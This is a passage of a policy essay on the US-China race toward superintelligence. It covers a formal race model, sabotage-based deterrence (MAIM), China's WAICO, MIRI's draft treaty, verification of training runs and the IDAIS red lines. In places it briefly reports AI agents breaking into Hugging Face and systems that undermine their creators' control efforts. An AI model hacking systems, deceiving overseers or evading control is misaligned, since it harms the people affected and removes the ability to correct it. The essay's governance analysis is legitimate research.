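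The leader would also have to keep its methods secret. A rival that could steal each new model might never fall far behind. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks such theft might continue well into a period of very rapid progress. He adds that even if China had the same models, it might have too few chips to compete.

The most disputed assumption is that greater intelligence would bring overwhelming military power. Its proponents imagine huge swarms of coordinated drones, cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating, and missile defences that let almost nothing through. But a nuclear power can deter an attack even if only a few of its warheads would survive. Delaney points out that governments can disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks. He thinks that even an ingenious attack, such as tiny drones jamming missile launchers, could leave dozens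 of warheads usable.

Writers also disagree about how much the leader can lose and still count as having won. Amadori and colleagues describe an advantage so large that the leader could disarm its opponents while losing little or nothing. In Delaney's definition, the leader is almost certain to win but might still lose some of its cities. A government would probably be much less willing to use the second kind of advantage.

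All of this assumes that the leader can control its own system. If it can't, finishing first gives it no advantage.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study how competition affects safety. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow the team down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing one.

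Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the rival has two options:

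- It can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It then wins and succeeds with a probability of about *s* − *d*, which is also what this option is worth to it.
- It can stay behind. The leader then wins and succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the rival.

The rival gains nothing by overtaking if

*s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*)

which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result without the algebra.

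| Lead (*d*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 0 | anything above 0 | 0 |

Supporters of an American lead are right that a larger lead leaves more room for caution. Doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 40% to 80%. With no lead, even slight enmity reduces safety to zero.

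People who want less hostility are also right, because in the derivation the rival's enmity limits the leader's safety, and halving that enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead. How careful American companies can be therefore depends partly on how badly Beijing expects to fare if those companies win. Aschenbrenner's proposal to offer China a share of the benefits would help if China believed the offer.

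The two sides conflict when a policy increases both the lead and the enmity. If chip controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised China's enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the chance of avoiding disaster would still be 40%. In this model, controls make the race safer only if they increase the lead proportionally more than the enmity. Nobody has measured either quantity for the United States and China.

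In the model, surprisingly, knowing more about the teams' capabilities can also increase the danger. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities that fall at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance rises to 67%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead. With five fully informed teams, it is 83%. This is a reason not to tell rivals about one's progress, though Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

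The model leaves out a lot. A safety discovery that didn't slow development could help both teams, but in the model all safety slows a team down. The leader also cares enough about disaster to give up its whole lead for precautions, whereas Trump treats the American lead as a reason not to slow down. And the losing team accepts defeat, while a real government might steal the leader's work, sabotage it or go to war.

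### Sabotage as a deterrent

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, proposed using the threat of sabotage to prevent a race. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect that no great power would let a rival build something that could destroy it. Each would threaten to disable the other's most dangerous AI projects, so neither would try to dominate.

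Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM would stop a project before it succeeded. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A state might start by spying, then use cyberattacks to spoil a training run, and attack data centres physically only if that failed. They think such threats are credible because the largest data centres are hard to put underground, most laboratories have poor security, and a few vulnerable suppliers make the best chips.

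To make this stable, states would tell each other what they would not tolerate, above all a huge fleet of AI systems developing its own successors without human researchers. They would avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival saw it as a drastic escalation. In time, they would let each other check what their data centres were doing.

Many critics doubt that states could agree on a clear red line. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI may take over research gradually, and a country could add computing power in steps that each seemed too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival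 has taken down the American power grid. But unlike a blackout, a breakthrough inside a laboratory might escape a rival's notice.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would struggle to track each other's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a policy of early sabotage gives governments more occasions to act on a wrong guess. *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of MIRI, the institute Soares runs, argues that the proposal does not meet the usual conditions for stable deterrence. Abecassis also warns that a self-improving system might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put that process at months to years.

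The hardest objection to answer comes from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They point out that a country would lose its project whether it gave in to the threat or the rival carried the threat out, so it might decide to continue and hope the rival doesn't act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined country would still have to spend time and money protecting its project, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This would delay the country but might not deter it. Their proposal works better if the threat covers only the riskiest methods, such as fully automated AI research, because the country could then give those up and keep the rest of its programme.

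Escalation is another danger. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), consider deterrence promising but expect it to slow AI development rather than stop it for good. They warn that if states made their projects resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. Their proposal is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which works only while each side's projects remain vulnerable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would combine resilience with mutual restraint and assurances.

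Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to happen, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are personal judgements and not fully independent, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight back.

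Chinese officials and scholars seem to have said little or nothing in public about MAIM, so the American debate relies on guesses about how China would react. Delaney gives two reasons why China might not attack. Beijing might share many Chinese experts' doubts about language models, and so not recognise the danger in time. It might also believe it could keep up by following closely behind.

### The triple risk of a race

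*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) makes a broader case against racing. It argues that a country that races could lose to its rival, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI it builds.

At most one country can win, and they see no guarantee that it would be the United States. They also doubt that an American victory would necessarily protect freedom, since an American leader could use superintelligence to become a dictator.

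War could start through miscalculation. A government cannot count a rival's AI capability the way it counts missiles, and existing tests often measure it badly. Secret cyberattacks might also have weakened one side without its knowledge, so both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win. Governments short of time might let AI make more decisions about nuclear weapons. Even an unfounded fear that AI could locate its submarines might make a country quicker to launch its missiles.

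Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a country would deliberately start a war to stop a rival's AI project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the project, and both China and the United States have nuclear weapons. The danger would increase if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly, or if there was a crisis over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips. Complacent leaders would be less likely to start such a war, but also less likely to respond to the threats that MAIM relies on.

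The third danger, loss of control, would threaten both countries. A race leaves less time, staff and money for alignment research, encourages secrecy, and makes joint safety work harder. Leaders might eventually accept a substantial risk of losing control because defeat seemed worse. In the race model, this would mean their enmity had risen above 1, a case that Armstrong and colleagues did not analyse.

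Rendall and colleagues say China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, and they fear that American talk of a race could provoke it to start. Much of their argument depends on China not already racing. If it were racing in secret, American restraint would make a Chinese victory more likely and would do less to prevent a loss of control.

They recommend that countries share safety research even without an agreement, because no country benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such a lock does not make a bomb more powerful, but some alignment methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, make AI more useful. Sharing a method for detecting deception would probably be less likely to speed up a rival.

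### Chinese fears of an American monopoly

Some Chinese writers worry more about permanent dependence on the United States than about a sudden American victory. In an article discussed by Arcesati and Creemers, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong see AI leadership as a tool the United States uses to maintain its hegemony. They expect generative AI to produce a monopolistic world of AI "haves and have-nots". Arcesati says such pessimism has become more common in China since Washington began restricting chip exports.

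Xi has been more hopeful, describing the AI revolution as a chance for China to "overtake on the curve", or pass the established leaders while the technology is changing. Huang and Yao think overtaking will be difficult. They suggest that China set up regional organisations that share training data and technology, cooperate on large models and help other countries build infrastructure. This could weaken an American monopoly even if China never took the lead.

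Their article carries little official weight, and it is about systems like ChatGPT, not a superintelligence that could defeat a nuclear power. They wrote it before DeepSeek's success in January 2025 and might be less pessimistic now.

Xi's phrase implies that a lead in AI need not last. Detailed Chinese arguments that no country could keep a lead in superintelligence are harder to find, and the best-developed ones come from Western critics of the race. A Chinese strategist could also doubt that an American monopoly would be permanent and still fear what the United States might do with it for a few years. In the race model, that fear would count as enmity and would give China a reason to take more risks to catch up.

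### What would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be whether the leader pulls further ahead as AI does more of the research. Analysts would have to compare what the systems can do as well as when they appeared, because if a rival stayed seven months behind while progress became twice as fast, the gap in capability would roughly double. If that gap shrank instead, a lasting lead would look much less likely.

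It would also help to know how rivals catch up. If rivals fell behind whenever companies kept their best models private and well secured, secrecy would be protecting the lead, but if they kept pace through their own research, better security would not protect it for long.

Researchers could partly check the race model by studying how long companies test their AI systems before release. The model predicts that a leader will test for longer when it is far ahead and less when a rival gets close. If companies that were far ahead used their lead to go faster instead of testing for longer, the safety argument for a larger lead would be much weaker.

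The military question is the hardest to settle in public. Navies could test whether AI helps them find submarines that are trying to hide, and cyber specialists could test whether it helps them break into copies of nuclear command systems. If AI repeatedly failed to help, that would be good evidence that nuclear deterrence could survive at least the early stages of superintelligence. But governments would keep most of these results secret, so each would know something about its own capabilities but have to guess about its rival's.

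## Who should make the rules and check that they are kept

A government has little reason to believe a rival's promise to slow down if it can only guess at the rival's progress. An agreement on superintelligence would therefore have to settle which countries take part, what they may not do, who checks that they comply, and what happens to a country that cheats. China's government has focused on including as many countries as possible. Western campaigners have proposed detailed limits and inspections, but no government has adopted them, and the US government opposes any global regulation.

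### China's initiatives

Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 is a short list of principles. China (2025) resubmitted it to a United Nations commission two years later, so it still represents official policy. Under these principles, all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system, and companies that sell AI abroad should respect the laws and sovereignty of their customers' countries. China also objects to blocs that obstruct other countries' AI development, an obvious reference to American export controls, and supports talks at the UN about a new international institution for AI.

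The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025. Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) printed the full text, which describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". Most of the plan's 13 points are about spreading AI, through data centres, shared data, open-source software and help for poorer countries. Under the one point on safety, governments would assess risks, test systems and share information about threats.

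Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the conference where the plan was released. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) listed 37 members by early August: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and South Africa, but not the United States, India, Japan or any EU country. China is the only member whose companies build models close to the frontier. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported 38 signatories by November.

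The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. On 9 November, Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported that China was the first country to ratify it. Vesti, a Russian state news outlet, reported Russia's acceptance nine days later. The Russian business site Klerk.ru said the agreement came into force on 26 November, but it gave the same date for Russia's own decree and may have confused the two.

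Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, analyzes the agreement article by article. A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to reach consensus, but if it can't, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. If all 38 signatories ratified, 26 would make a quorum and 18 of those could pass a decision. China would have no veto, though as the founder and host it would presumably have considerable influence.

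Magliveras thinks WAICO could issue legally binding principles without negotiating another treaty. But WAICO covers only civilian AI, and he mentions no inspectors or penalties. Members can leave with a year's notice. Companies may contribute money if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes, so an AI developer could help fund the body that coordinates standards for the developer's own products.

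Most of WAICO's planned work is practical: matching countries that need AI with suppliers, training officials and engineers, aligning technical standards and supporting open-source software. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow quoted in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks that so far it mostly brings together work China was already doing with individual countries. Members have since held a first summit in Beijing, where Iran asked for an ethics department and affordable access to computing power and models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

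### The United Nations, sovereignty and superintelligence

China's emphasis on the UN suits both Beijing and many developing countries. Developing countries hold most of the votes in the General Assembly, and many worry more about lacking AI than about having too much of it. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China can offer developing countries training, equipment and cheap models, and gains supporters for its positions at the UN.

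In Chinese diplomacy, sovereignty means that each government decides how to regulate AI at home, including what a chatbot may say about politics. A government could also cite sovereignty to keep foreign inspectors out of its data centres, but it need not. China accepts international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it joined in the 1990s.

Neither the Initiative nor the Action Plan mentions superintelligence. The closest passage is the Initiative's request that AI always remain under human control. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that Xi repeated this request in Shanghai in July 2026. The request would cover a superintelligence, but China has not proposed a level of capability at which developers should stop, or explained what they should do if they could not keep control. The WAICO agreement is just as general.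 Magliveras lists among its purposes dealing collectively with AI's "risks, challenges and impacts".

A call to stop would also be hard to combine with the rest of the programme. Countries are joining WAICO to get AI, and they may be less interested in an organisation that might tell them, or their supplier, to wait.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose president is Soares, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead it and other countries would join. The treaty would forbid any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the research group Epoch's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep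 them at a registered site that inspectors could monitor.

The number 16 looks absurdly small, but there is a reason for it. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in real training. Sixteen of them would reach the limit in

10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

which is about five years. A group small enough to escape registration would therefore be too slow to matter much. The 750 or so chips that a Chinese company can rent without an American licence would get there in less than six weeks.

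A fixed limit on computing power becomes weaker as methods improve. If better algorithms make computing power three times as effective every year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, then after three years a training run at the limit would achieve as much as a run 27 times larger does with today's methods. That is more computing than GPT-4 used. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research into better methods. This may be the hardest part to enforce, because a few people can work on an algorithm without a large building or unusually high electricity use.

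Governments that suspected a violation could respond in stages, starting with pressure and ending, if necessary, with an attack on the facility. This resembles the threat of sabotage in MAIM, except that the countries would have agreed in advance on what was forbidden. Carrying out such a threat against a nuclear power would still be dangerous.

### An agency on the nuclear model, or allies first

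In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested something less drastic, an agency for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would inspect and audit projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could restrict how companies released the results. Guterres supported a similar agency a month later.

The IAEA checks what governments declare about their nuclear material, using measurements, cameras and seals. It can't punish violations itself. In 2006 its board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which then imposed sanctions. An AI agency that worked the same way would mostly be inspecting the United States and China, and each could veto any Security Council penalty against itself. The agency could report a violation, but the other country would have to decide how to respond.

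Nuclear material is also easier to control than AI. Enriched uranium is scarce and hard to make, and a country that gives some away has less left. A trained model fits on a few hard drives, and anyone who obtains it can copy it.

Others would begin with allies. Countries that trust each other can agree faster, and the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan between them control most of the supply chain for advanced chips. They could offer access to chips only to countries that accept their rules. Amodei's plan, for example, begins with companies in democracies and reaches China last. The network of AI safety institutes that nine countries and the EU launched in November 2024 is a modest precedent. Its members compare testing methods but can't stop a model.

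### Washington against global rules, and where Europe differs

The Trump administration rejects nearly all of this. In September 2025, Kratsios told the UN that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to exert centralised control over AI, and he gave a similar speech to the Security Council a year later. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, argued that such bodies promote burdensome rules and that Chinese companies try to shape their standards. The administration is willing to talk to the Chinese government directly, but not through a global organisation.

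In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint a 40-member scientific panel on AI. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while China and European governments voted in favour. The panel can only write reports. Magliveras notes that neither it nor the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, can produce binding rules.

European governments are also more willing to sign treaties. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. According to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), the convention imposes legal duties on any state that ratifies it, whereas earlier international texts were voluntary. The first signatories included Britain, the EU and the United States, then under Joe Biden, according to the Council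 of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that the EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026. The convention protects human rights and democracy, does not cover national defence, and sets no limit on how capable a system may be.

The EU's own AI Act has more force. Developers of the most powerful models have to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The accompanying code of practice counts loss of control among these risks. The act applies to American and Chinese companies that sell in the EU, but it doesn't forbid superintelligence, and it exempts military systems.

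Europe is not united either. In February 2025, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which France, Germany and China signed. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did not do enough on national security. Serbia is a founding member of WAICO, and Georgia has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe's convention.

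The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | Who takes part | What it restricts | Who checks | What happens to a violator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) and Action Plan (2025) | All countries, mainly through the UN | No particular system; general principles, including human control | Each government | Nothing specified |
| WAICO (2026) | Any state; 38 signatories by November 2026 | Nothing so far; civilian AI only | No inspectors in Magliveras's account | No penalties in his account |
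| MIRI's draft treaty (2025) | The United States and China, then others | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | An international technical body | Pressure at first, and force as a last resort |
| Agency on the nuclear model | Countries with large AI projects | Projects above a set level of capability or computing power | International inspectors | A report to a political body, where great powers may have vetoes |
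| Allies first | The United States and other democracies, with China later | Unsafe development by members, and chip sales to outsiders | Outside evaluators and export officials | Loss of access to chips or markets |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | States that ratify it | Uses of AI that violate human rights | Each state, which reports to the others | No fines or sanctions |

### What inspectors could see

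Counting chips is the natural place to start. Few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors could record each one as it leaves the factory and later check that it is where its owner says it is. The count would put a rough ceiling on how much training a country could do, but it would not show what the chips were used for, and it would miss those sold before it began. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. That range is wide enough that a large secret project could go undetected. China would also have to let foreigners count the chips that its factories make for Huawei.

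Inspecting data centres would show where the chips are. Satellites can spot large sites by their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and inspectors inside can count machines and examine how they are connected. How much satellites could find depends on what the treaty forbids. The table assumes H100 chips, a 90-day run, and 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

| Size of training run | Chips needed | Power needed |
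|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations (MIRI's limit) | about 320 | 0.45 megawatts |
| 2 × 10²⁵ (roughly GPT-4) | about 6,400 | 9 megawatts |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (among the largest runs of 2025) | about 160,000 | 225 megawatts |

A site that uses 225 megawatts is very hard to hide, but one that uses 0.45 megawatts could be mistaken for a supermarket. A strict limit gives more protection against superintelligence but is much harder to verify from outside, because it also covers these small sites. MIRI's draft therefore has to rely on tracking nearly every chip.

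Inspectors may struggle to tell training from ordinary use even inside a data centre. Companies increasingly train models by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks and rewarding the successes, and much of that work uses the chips in the same way as answering customers' questions.

The third method is to make developers declare their training runs. Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, described how this could work in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. The developer would hand over a log of the run, including the data and settings, and inspectors would repeat short sections of the run to see whether they got the same model. A mismatch would mean the developer had done something it had not declared.

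Inspectors could learn far more from this than from a count of chips, including how large a run was and perhaps whether the developer had trained the model for a forbidden purpose such as hacking. But the method can't reveal a run on chips that inspectors don't know about, so it still depends on an accurate count. It also shows how a company trained a model rather than what the model will do, so inspectors could not have predicted from even an honest declaration that OpenAI's agents would break into Hugging Face.

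Secrecy makes all of this harder, because training logs contain a company's most valuable methods and a foreign inspector with access to them might be a spy. Shavit's scheme reduces the problem by letting inspectors repeat the checks on machines at a site both sides trust, but the two governments would first have to agree on the machines. Military projects are a bigger difficulty because WAICO, the Council of Europe's convention and the EU's AI Act all leave them out, so a defence ministry could build a superintelligence that none of the three covers.

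Open-weight models cause a different problem, because inspectors can check how a developer trained one but can't find every copy after publication or see what people do with it. Someone could also take a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train and improve it with a few hundred chips, which is why MIRI's draft has a separate, lower limit for further training. On the other hand, anyone can examine a published model for dangerous abilities, so its developer can't easily misrepresent what it does. WAICO's support for open-source AI still conflicts with any treaty that depends on keeping the strongest models in a few monitored places.

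### Does China's plan lack limits?

Western critics say that China is offering an organisation without enforceable rules. Blablová finds WAICO vague and doubts that the announcement will lead to concrete projects. Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19, writing in the same CEIAS collection, worries instead that WAICO's training courses and technical standards will make state control of information seem normal, without WAICO needing any formal power. SESEC leaves open whether members will have a real say or just adopt Chinese standards.

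*Conflicting views* (Khodachek and Leksyutina, 2026), a China Daily essay by two Russian academics, defends China's approach by describing governance as a condition for progress that brings practical benefits to poorer countries. A defender could add that the West has no international limit on superintelligence either, since the Council of Europe's convention contains none and Washington opposes the idea. WAICO might also do some good without enforcement. Blablová points out that some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones, and that WAICO could help by encouraging stricter testing.

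These are fair replies to the charge that WAICO is useless, but they do not answer the charge about superintelligence. If a Chinese or American company were about to lose control of a system, nothing in the agreement as Magliveras describes it would let WAICO stop the company, or even learn of the danger.

### Do Western plans fix the existing hierarchy?

China objects that Western rules would keep the leaders in AI ahead. In his July speech, Xi opposed both stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. Khodachek and Leksyutina contrast China's plan with American policies that, in their view, reserve the most advanced AI for members of an alliance. They cite the Genesis Mission, which combines data from US national laboratories with private computing power and gives access to trusted researchers.

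The charge is largely accurate for plans that begin with allies, since keeping a lead is part of their purpose. Their supporters reply that some country will lead anyway, and that it should be one whose courts and voters can restrain its government. An African government that just wants to buy computing power is unlikely to accept that argument.

A treaty that halts work on superintelligence is different because the leading countries would give up the most. American companies are training models far above MIRI's limit, while a farm ministry in Kenya could go on using existing models. But the chips, factories and best engineers would stay where they are now, so if the halt ever ended, the same few countries would start again in the lead.

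The nuclear treaty that the IAEA helps to enforce shows how such a bargain could work and why developing countries are suspicious of it. States without nuclear weapons accepted inspections and were promised help with civilian nuclear power. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised to work towards disarmament, but many of the other states complain that the five have not done so. An AI treaty could similarly offer computing power for hospitals and universities in return for inspections, which is close to what Iran requested in Beijing. To avoid the same complaint, the United States and China would have to let inspectors into their largest data centres from the beginning.

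## How far experts in China and the West agree

Chinese and Western scientists have jointly proposed limits on AI that go well beyond what their governments have accepted, including international audits of each country's rules. These statements are the best evidence that people on both sides fear losing control of AI, but they show only what a small, invited group will support in public. Researchers have looked for broader evidence by comparing official documents and surveying scientists, students and the public.

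### Five meetings since 2023

Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin held the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), an announcement by CHAI, the Berkeley research centre that Russell founded, presented the meeting as preparation for that autumn's AI Safety Summit. The scientists asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also asked governments to define red lines that would require any system crossing them to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies.

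At the next three meetings, participants worked out what the lines should be and how to enforce them. The table's signatory counts come from the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

| Meeting | Signatories | Working in mainland China | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | 4 | Joint action and safety research |
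| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 | Five red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 11 | Emergency preparedness and verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 | Deception and escape from human control |

The Beijing lines are the most specific thing the group has agreed. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- have the ability to reproduce or upgrade itself unless people expressly agree and take part
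- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

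The line on deception protects the other four, because regulators could hardly enforce a ban on self-copying if a system could hide the ability during tests. But words such as "unduly" and "serious" are open to interpretation. OpenAI's agents came close to the line on cyberattacks when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but people could still argue about whether the harm was serious enough to cross it. The line on self-improvement also has a gap, because it sets no limit on how fast models improve as long as people approve the changes and help to make them. Under those conditions, Claude can write most of Anthropic's new code, as it already does, without crossing the line.

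To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above a certain size or capability. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard. Developers would have to use testing, numerical guarantees or mathematical proof to show that their systems would not cross the lines.

In Venice that September, the group turned to what governments should do before anyone knows how to give such a proof. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) begins by admitting that the science needed to control very advanced AI does not yet exist. It has three proposals:

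- **Emergency preparedness.** Each country would have an authority that could detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together to agree on model registration, incident reports, tripwires and plans for a disaster.
- **Safety assurance.** There would be early-warning thresholds below the red lines. Above a threshold, testing alone would no longer be enough, and the developer would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that the design is safe. Governments could forbid further training until independent experts had approved it.
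- **Verification research.** Governments and philanthropists would pay for ways to check what developers, and eventually other states, say about their AI. These might include audits, software records and devices built into chips.

A safety case is close to what Russell wants from AI developers and what regulators already expect from nuclear power stations. Chinese scientists have therefore endorsed a demand much stricter than their own government's rules, which mostly concern content.

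The Beijing and Venice texts describe loss of control as a possibility. At the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists said that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They again called for red lines, this time ones that outsiders could verify. They also asked for research into systems that are safe by design, rather than made safe afterwards.

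The latest meeting was at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell among the signatories. The signatories predicted that within a year, people with very limited resources, such as lone criminals, would gain some of the hacking abilities of a state. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of AI hacking ability that would trigger tests and a delayed release. According to the text published by Tsinghua AIR, they wanted this in a "legal compact" because voluntary promises were not enough.

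Loss of control comes last in the London statement, perhaps because the scientists thought governments would cooperate more easily against criminals and terrorists. Three months later, though, a leading company's own agents caused the most serious incident of the year, with no criminal involved.

### What the signatures are worth

The Chinese signatories include people with practical responsibility for AI. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, and ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, signed the Beijing red lines. Two staff members of CAICT, the government-affiliated institute that tests Chinese models, signed in Shanghai. The leading American companies are less well represented. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, but no chief executive of a leading American AI company is on any of the four lists.

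Zhang Peng's signature on the red lines did not bind Zhipu, however. The company later missed the deadline it had accepted in Seoul for publishing a safety framework. It helped publish a framework in November 2026, more than two and a half years after Zhang signed.

The organisers also chose whom to invite, and people who think extreme risks are nonsense have little reason to attend a meeting about them. We should therefore expect some agreement at such a meeting even if most scientists disagreed. Silicon UK reported that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who took part in Beijing, found "remarkable agreement" there. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says that Chinese officials responded to the red lines with enthusiasm. But the account comes from people close to the meetings, and officials are usually polite to eminent visitors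 and their hosts.

Many of the names recur. Yao is the only person working in mainland China who signed all four statements in the table, but Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Zhang Ya-Qin each signed three. The five meetings are therefore much weaker evidence of agreement than five separate groups reaching the same conclusion would be.

The statements also leave out the subjects on which the signatories would disagree most. In the Venice statement, the signatories ask governments to treat safety as an area for cooperation, separate from competition over AI capabilities. This allowed a scientist at Anthropic, which wants tighter controls on chips for China, to sign alongside Chinese scientists whose laboratories need those chips. The Shanghai signatories included Dan Hendrycks, who proposed deterring rivals with the threat of sabotage, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks China is not racing to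 AGI.

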